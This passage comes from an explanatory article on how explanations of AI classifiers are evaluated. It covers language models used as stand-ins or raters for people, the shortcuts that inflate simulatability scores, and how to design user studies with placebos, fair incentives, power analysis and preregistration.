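In every task, the explanations that helped the agent most also helped people most. The first comparison is the weakest because the agent received an explanation of the output it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal's participants did not.

The agents also did far better than people, so their scores don't predict human accuracy well. An agent's failure is more informative, because if an agent can't use an explanation after 1,000 practice examples, a crowd worker with 15 probably can't either, unless the worker has knowledge of the subject that the agent lacks. Agents can't show whether an explanation will persuade people to accept wrong answers, because they lack human biases. Chen and colleagues intend the method to inform user studies, not replace them.

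### A language model that makes the predictions

ConSim, which needs no training, tests concept-based explanations by prompting a language model to predict a classifier's outputs. In one task, the classifier guesses people's occupations from short biographies. The prompt may include 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies, which come without explanations.

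GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 ranked the explanation methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would produce the same ranking.

They cite some indirect support from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, in which Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models retake a study designed for people. The study compared two kinds of explanation for an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. The two best language models matched six of its nine statistical results. All seven did best at predicting the app's outputs and worst at reproducing people's confidence.

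### High scores without an explanation

Some of the same researchers later found serious problems with ConSim. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with four newer language models and six datasets, and added feature attributions and written rationales.

As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier had got half of the cases wrong. The score is

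score = ½ · r + ½ · w

where r is the share of the classifier's right outputs that the language model predicts, and w is the share of its mistakes that the language model predicts. Always giving the true label makes r equal to 1 and w equal to 0, for a score of 0.5.

Yet on several datasets the language models scored above 0.7 when the prompt contained only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. Even if r is 1, w must be 0.4 for a score of 0.7. If the hotel classifier had misread 10 of 20 reviews, a language model would need to predict at least four of those ten mistakes to predict 14 of the classifier's 20 answers correctly.

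Poché and colleagues suggest that the language models were mainly solving the classification task themselves. Solving it perfectly would score only 0.5. To score higher, the language models must often have given the same wrong answers as the classifier, perhaps because both misread the same ambiguous texts. On film reviews, where the language models nearly always gave the true label, they matched the classifier only about half the time.

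Explanations changed the scores very little. For three of the four language models, concept-based explanations generally added one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with explanations. One method explained "dentist" with sensible words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". But both methods scored 0.712 on average for the group of occupations that included dentists.

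This shows that a high score alone is almost no evidence of an explanation's quality. It doesn't prove that the language models ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little they could use.

### Hidden labels and a second shortcut

ConSim addresses this shortcut by hiding the class names. "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0", so the language model can't answer just by reading the biography. It has to infer what Class_0 means from the examples and explanations.

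Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It doesn't describe how the classifier reached its output, but a language model that reads it can work out what the hidden labels mean and again solve the task itself.

This empty explanation raised the average score by 0.138 over no explanation, more than any real method did. The best real method, a sparse autoencoder, raised it by about 0.116, and all of that gain could have come from hints about the labels. When the class names were visible, the empty explanation raised the score by only 0.002.

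The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. The researchers recommend using better language models, choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve itself, and including a comparison with an explanation that only reveals the labels. People could also solve the task without the explanation or just read the labels from it, but a study with people would at least measure how often they do.

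### A model of how people reason

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, began by studying how people use explanations. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, such as whether it would call a wine high or low quality. Some explanations used bars to show how much each feature mattered, and others also showed which way each one pushed the output.

When the bars showed direction, everyone roughly added them up, but when they didn't, people used several strategies. Some looked for patterns in the bar lengths and ignored the wine's acidity or alcohol content, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

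The researchers turned these strategies into a program. In several of them, it compares a new case with remembered ones, and each remembered case has the weight

S = exp(−α · d + A), with A = −λ · ln(Δt)

Here d is how different the two cases are, α is how much differences matter, and Δt is the time since the person saw the remembered case. The researchers set the forgetting rate, λ, at 0.5, so a case seen four times as long ago has half the weight.

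They then fitted the program to the answers of 335 online participants. Virtual participants built from the fitted settings closely matched the accuracy of the real groups (correlation 0.988), which is partly to be expected because the settings came from the same people.

CoAX also fitted individual answers more closely than three ordinary machine learning programs did. But on a measure that penalises extra settings, where lower scores are better, its lead was small for people who saw no bars or bars without directions. For people who saw directional bars, CoAX came third of the four, scoring 25.7 against 21.3 and 22.3 for the top two, although the paper marks it as the best.

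CoAX is most useful for suggesting why an explanation fails. When people saw bars without directions, the program matched 22% to 35% of sessions to a strategy that ignored the bars. A designer could then add directions and test the new version on people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran virtual experiments, but say firm conclusions still require real participants.

### Replaying human studies

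Some researchers already use a substitute's score to estimate how useful an explanation is to people. Sun, for example, estimates how useful highlighted words would be by measuring how well a second model predicts the first model's outputs. The best evidence for this kind of substitution comes from *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which adapted five human studies for 14 language models.

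They compared rankings of explanations instead of raw scores, because a language model can be wrong about every score and still get the order right. Suppose people average μᵢ with one explanation and μⱼ with another, and the language model's averages are off by εᵢ and εⱼ. The order is safe if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

For instance, if people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, and the language model's scores are 15 points too high for the first and 20 too high for the second, the model scores 85% and 80%, which keeps the explanations in the same order. If people scored 62% and 60%, the same errors would give 77% and 80% and reverse the order. Language models are therefore least reliable as substitutes for people when choosing between explanations that are nearly equally good.

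The average correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random ranking of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time. Getting the whole order right is a stricter test, and the language models did so in 18 of 42 attempts in those three studies, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This is evidence of agreement, but it is weaker than 42 independent attempts would provide, because language models tend to share training data and behave similarly.

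The human rankings are uncertain too. In one study, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with different explanations. Repeating the study with new participants might change that order. The researchers also left a task with written biographies out of the main results, because the language models did so well unaided that explanations could help them only a little. A similar problem arose in ConSim.

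Even when language models rank explanations in the right order, they may get the size of the benefit wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models could reproduce the direction of an effect on people's judgements of news headlines, but not necessarily its size. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations appeared to help language models far more than they helped people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking language models against people in every new application.

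### Language models as raters

Language models can also judge explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 48 people, each of whom rated six explanations from a single case.

Even a language model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would share the weaknesses of those ratings. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME were almost uncorrelated (−0.13) with a computed test of how far the output changed when the researchers removed the most important inputs. GPT-5.4 could not examine the classifier, but the prompt named the explanation method. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings largely on the methods' reputations.

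How closely language models agree with human judges depends on what they are judging. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studied AI-written explanations of models' inner workings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, language models and people agreed at 0.75 on the quality of the descriptions but only 0.48 on whether the plans for checking them were sound. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), agreement between several language models and a legal expert who judged explanations of court outcomes was 0.2 to 0.4. That study covered 30 documents, so its figures are rough.

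Language models also have biases as raters, some of which people share. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that language models and people both gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The people disagreed with each other much more than the language models did, so agreement among AI ratings can hide disagreement among people. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated AI-written feedback more favourably than people did, and feedback from teaching assistants less favourably. If the same bias applies to explanations, a language model would be a poor judge for comparing human-written explanations with AI-written ones.

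### Where substitutes are worth using

The most reasonable use of language models is to screen explanations before testing them on people. A retailer with a dozen candidate explanations and three fraud analysts can't test them all at work. It could first drop those that don't help a trained agent, then check the rest with several language models. One language model isn't enough, because average agreement with the human studies in Kenny and colleagues' work ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

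Language models can also help with pilot tests. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using them to check a study's questions for problems before people answer them. If several models misread a question, the researcher can easily reword it, and a false alarm does little harm. Language models may be more useful as additional raters than as replacements for human ones. *ACORN* (2024) found that adding a language model to two human raters improved the combined ratings, but adding one to three or more made no difference or made them worse.

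Language models cannot yet replace a test of whether people make better decisions, particularly when a fluent explanation might persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Replacing professionals would save the most, but there is little evidence on how well language models can do it. Only one of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues replayed involved professionals, 70 healthcare workers who used explanations to improve a model's training data. Four of the studies tested whether language models ranked explanations as people had, and agreement was weakest in the one with healthcare workers (0.57 on average). Two of the 14 language models had negative correlations with the professionals' results.

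## How should a user study of explanations be designed?

A convincing study starts from a decision that the explanation is supposed to improve. It compares people who see the explanation with people who see only the AI's answer, and with people who see a meaningless imitation of the explanation. It includes enough people to detect any improvement that would matter. Most published studies do not meet this standard, and most papers on explainable AI include no user study.

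### How common user studies are

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", and read the 253 papers that remained. Of these, 128 tested their explanations on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

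The true share is almost certainly higher, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search looked for "human" or "user" near words such as "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues note that even if the true share were ten times their figure, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people.

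Other estimates are somewhat higher. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences. They had a language model read the papers, and it agreed with them on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included evaluations with users.

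Suh and colleagues measured how many papers include a user study. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) instead assessed the quality of the studies in 607 papers that all had one. That is nearly five times the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, which is another sign that their earlier search missed many.

According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the studies had no baseline for comparison and no placebo explanations. Most were also hard to reproduce, didn't discuss their limitations, and poorly reflected real users and conditions of use. Suh and colleagues found similar problems in their set of 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with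 grammatical errors.

### Name the decision and the possible gain

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves someone's decisions. A researcher should therefore first write down what the person can choose, which facts determine the best choice, how common those facts are, and how to score the result. At the hotel chain, staff might read each review and decide whether to call the guest. The right choice depends on whether the guest has a serious complaint, as perhaps 20% of guests do.

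Participants also need to know how their decisions will be scored. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call participants' decisions bad if the scoring relied on information the participants weren't given. If the hotel chain considers a missed complaint five times as bad as a needless call, staff who don't know this might reasonably treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

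The next step is to work out how much any explanation could help. Guo and colleagues compare two imaginary decision-makers, both perfectly rational. One knows only how common complaints are, and the other also makes the best possible use of each review:

largest possible gain = R(review) − R(no review)

R is the average score. Suppose for simplicity that every mistake counts the same. The first decision-maker never telephones anyone and is right 80% of the time. If the second is right 95% of the time, reading reviews well can raise accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

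Guo and colleagues also recommend a pilot without explanations, because people may already achieve most of that gain on their own. If staff are right 93% of the time without help, an explanation that helps them read the reviews perfectly would add only 2 percentage points. Detecting so small a difference would take thousands of participants, so the researcher would do better to find a harder task.

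They applied this check to Bansal and colleagues' experiments with beer and book reviews, and found that the explanations contained very little useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. They conclude that the check would have predicted the disappointing results. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had made the prediction before anyone knew the results.

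The same mathematics implies that a perfectly rational person who had the input and the model's output would learn nothing from most explanations, because a program computes them from that information. Any benefit comes from helping imperfect people notice or use information they already have. A researcher can calculate the largest possible gain in advance, but needs an experiment to find out how much of it people achieve.

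One objection is that explanations sometimes matter because the chosen score is wrong. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might then approve the loan, even if doing so made repayment predictions less accurate. A study that scores only accuracy would count that choice as a mistake. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified.

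### Choose participants who resemble the users

The best participants for the hotel chain's study are its own complaints staff. A researcher who can recruit only crowd workers should at least ask them what they know about AI, because people with a technical background respond differently to explanations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, by Peters and Carman, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of the 152 studies meant to test only lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background.

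Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. They counted a paper if it had even one sentence such as "users prefer" where "our participants preferred" would have been accurate, so some of the 150 may only be loosely worded. The wording still matters to a hotel manager who wants to know whether a result from 30 computer science students applies to her staff.

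### Give every possible cause its own comparison

An explanation usually arrives together with an AI's answer, in a display that looks scientific. To separate these influences, the researcher can assign people at random to four groups:

| What the group sees | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The review | – |
| The review and the verdict | The value of the AI's answer |
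| The same, with random words highlighted | The effect of any highlighting |
| The same, with LIME's words highlighted | The value of highlighting the right words |

The LIME study's experiments had no group that did the task without explanations, and studies with placebos are still unusual. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews shows why a placebo matters. LIME's highlighting raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but random highlighting, the placebo, raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). LIME's choice of words may therefore have contributed only about 3 points, and even that difference could be due to chance. Without the placebo group, all 10 points would have looked like a benefit of that choice.

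A placebo should match the real explanation in everything except its information. If LIME highlights six words in two colours, so should the placebo. It should also be believable. Participants who notice that the highlighting is nonsense may start to distrust the AI, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. Researchers can check for this by asking participants afterwards what they thought of the highlighting.

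When participants are scarce, as the fraud analysts were, each person can work under all four conditions, with different reviews in each. The order of the conditions should vary randomly between people so that practice can't explain the results, as it could in the first fraud study.

### Choose cases that can tell good judgement from trust

In a prediction test, the explanation must not reveal the answer. Researchers should therefore follow Hase and Bansal and never ask participants to predict an output they have already seen explained.

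People deciding whether to accept a model's verdict have to see it, so every group must see the same information about it. If the explanation group sees "91% negative" and the comparison group sees only "negative", any gain may come from the probability rather than the highlighted words.

The test also needs enough wrong verdicts. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who judges 40 reviews will see only four mistakes, too few to measure overreliance well. With 20 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, the researcher can measure how often participants accept each kind, then calculate how accurate they would be at the classifier's real error rate. In the earlier fake-review example, staff with the informative explanation accepted 90% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, so they were 80% accurate with an even mix. With this classifier's real error rate, they would be 88% accurate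 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7).

This assumes that people accept verdicts at the same rates whatever the share of mistakes. They may not, since someone who keeps catching errors will become more suspicious. A researcher with the money could test the assumption by adding a group that sees mistakes at the real rate.

### Pay for accuracy

Participants paid a fixed fee earn the most per hour by clicking through quickly, so researchers often add a bonus for right answers. But, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out, people earn the same bonus whether they worked out the answer or copied the AI's.

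Paying participants for each right answer can reward them for ignoring the explanations and copying the AI. Suppose each right answer earns 10p, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a participant working alone is right 70% of the time. Copying then earns an average of 8p per question, while working alone earns 7p. One of the bonus schemes in *When Thinking Pays Off* is meant to remove this incentive by making the two strategies pay about the same. In this example, that would take about 11.4p for each right answer the participant reached alone.

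Showing participants equal numbers of right and wrong AI verdicts has a similar effect at no extra cost. Copying the AI then earns only 5p per question on average, so participants earn more by thinking for themselves, as long as they are still accurate on the chosen cases. But if employees at the hotel chain can safely copy the AI at work, a study that discourages copying will show how well they could use explanations, which may be better than how they will use them in practice.

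A bonus doesn't guarantee that participants will try hard or understand how it works. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, participants could expect to earn from £11.40 to £13.80 an hour depending on performance, so doing well raised their pay by only about a fifth. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* cautions that participants may not understand a scheme even if it rewards the right behaviour in theory. A few practice questions that show how the bonus is calculated can help them understand it.

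### Recruit enough people

A power analysis calculates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Peters and Carman found no such analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative studies, and no stated reason for the sample size in 194 of all 220 studies.

Suppose staff accept or reject verdicts correctly 50% of the time with a placebo, and the hotel chain would consider the real explanations worthwhile if they raised this to 65%. The researcher conventionally accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each person gives one answer, the number of people needed in each group is

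n = [1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.65, and m is their average, 0.575. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The formula gives about 170 people per group. With 25 per group, the study would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

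A study needs far more people to detect a smaller improvement. Detecting a rise from 50% to 57.5%, half the original improvement, would take about 690 people per group, roughly four times as many. Detecting the rise from 93% to 95% in the earlier example would take about 2,200 per group.

Most studies ask each person several questions, which helps, but as with Hase and Bansal's participants, many answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each person gives k answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, then

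effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Suppose 25 people each give 8 answers, and the correlation is 0.1. Dividing the 200 answers by 1.7 gives about 118, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. A researcher who treats all 200 as independent will report too narrow a margin of error and find too many "significant" effects.

To get the equivalent of 170 independent answers, the researcher needs 289 actual answers, which means 37 people per group. Asking each person more questions would also help, but each added question would help less. If 25 people gave 40 answers each, their 1,000 answers would be equivalent to about 204 independent ones, and more questions could never raise the total for those 25 people above 250.

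The correlation helps the researcher when each person tries every condition, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the effect of differences in skill. The choice of reviews also matters, because if everyone judges the same eight, researchers may learn little about the hundreds of others that staff will read next month, however many people take part.

Peters and Carman warn that a study can also be too large, because even a trivial improvement will become statistically significant with enough people. Reporting the size of the improvement with its margin of error solves most of this problem. It also lets readers see whether a non-significant result rules out a useful benefit or the sample was too small to tell.

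### Register the analysis beforehand

A researcher with four groups could compare their accuracy, speed, confidence or satisfaction, for everyone or only for experienced staff, and with or without the participants who rushed. With so many comparisons, some will probably look impressive by chance. Registration means publishing a dated plan, before collecting any data, that fixes the main comparison, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical test. The researcher can still explore the data afterwards, but readers will know which results are exploratory.

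For the hotel study, the main comparison might be between accuracy with LIME's highlighting and accuracy with random highlighting. The plan should also state which result would count against the explanations. Similarly, Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for explainability papers includes whether any experiment could refute the main claim.

In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins, who has read hundreds of experimental papers in the field, argues that any experimental field that has not changed its practices in the past decade deserves suspicion. Registering studies is a change that takes little effort, and a small team can do it as easily as a large one.

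### Are user studies the right priority?

Pičulin and colleagues think explainable AI can't advance without better user studies, because explanations are meant to meet people's needs. They call for higher standards in these studies, more recognition for researchers who run them well, and less reliance on computed scores.

Moshkovitz and colleagues say researchers should first settle what an explanation is for, which properties it needs, how to test it, and how anyone will act on it. In their survey of 617 papers, 77% proposed new methods but only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. Still, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately, though people who liked the methods may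 have been more willing to answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues address the objection that, in deep learning, useful methods came before theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their methods improving because their models' predictions kept getting better, while explainable AI lacks a clear signal of progress. A reliable gain over a placebo in a well-designed study would be such a signal, so this reply also supports Pičulin and colleagues' case. The two groups' positions are similar in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want tests of whether explanations improve people's performance, and would trust a computed score only after someone had shown that it predicts performance on the task in question.

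Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) disagree more sharply in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They want researchers to define mathematically what makes an explanation correct before designing a method, and they think human judgement is not enough to validate the method. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it sounds right.

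Their main example is the suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model correct another input. Suppose the hotel chain predicts the quality of a guest's stay from the score the guest gave and the score that guest usually gives. A guest who gives 7 out of 10 but usually gives 9 probably had a bad stay. The model subtracts the usual score from the new one, so an explanation from LIME or SHAP will show the usual score of 9 counting against the stay. A manager might conclude that guests who usually give high scores have worse stays, even if the data contain no such connection.

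Haufe and colleagues show that common faithfulness scores don't detect this problem, because the model does get worse when a researcher removes the usual score. A prediction test could miss it too, since the manager could correctly predict that a higher usual score would lower the model's output and still be wrong about her guests. Guo and colleagues' point about naming the decision applies here, because the explanation would help her if she wanted to predict the model but mislead her if she wanted to know which guests to look after.

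Some of Haufe and colleagues' arguments against human evaluation are weaker. They cite studies in which explanations did not improve people's performance as evidence that human biases get in the way of evaluating explanations, but a good study should find no benefit if an explanation doesn't help people. Their own proposed process also starts by asking users what they need to know, and they accept that no formal proof can show that a definition captures what those users meant.

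Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, take a position in between. They value user studies for testing how well an explanation is presented and delivered, but would validate the technical parts of the system separately. Following this approach, the hotel chain could first run its explanation method on artificial data to check whether it can tell a sign of a bad stay from a mere correction. This check costs little, and a method that fails it may not be worth an expensive study with staff. The exception is an explanation that only has to help people decide whether to rely on an answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such an explanation may not need to be faithful, so it could fail the technical check and still pass a test with people.
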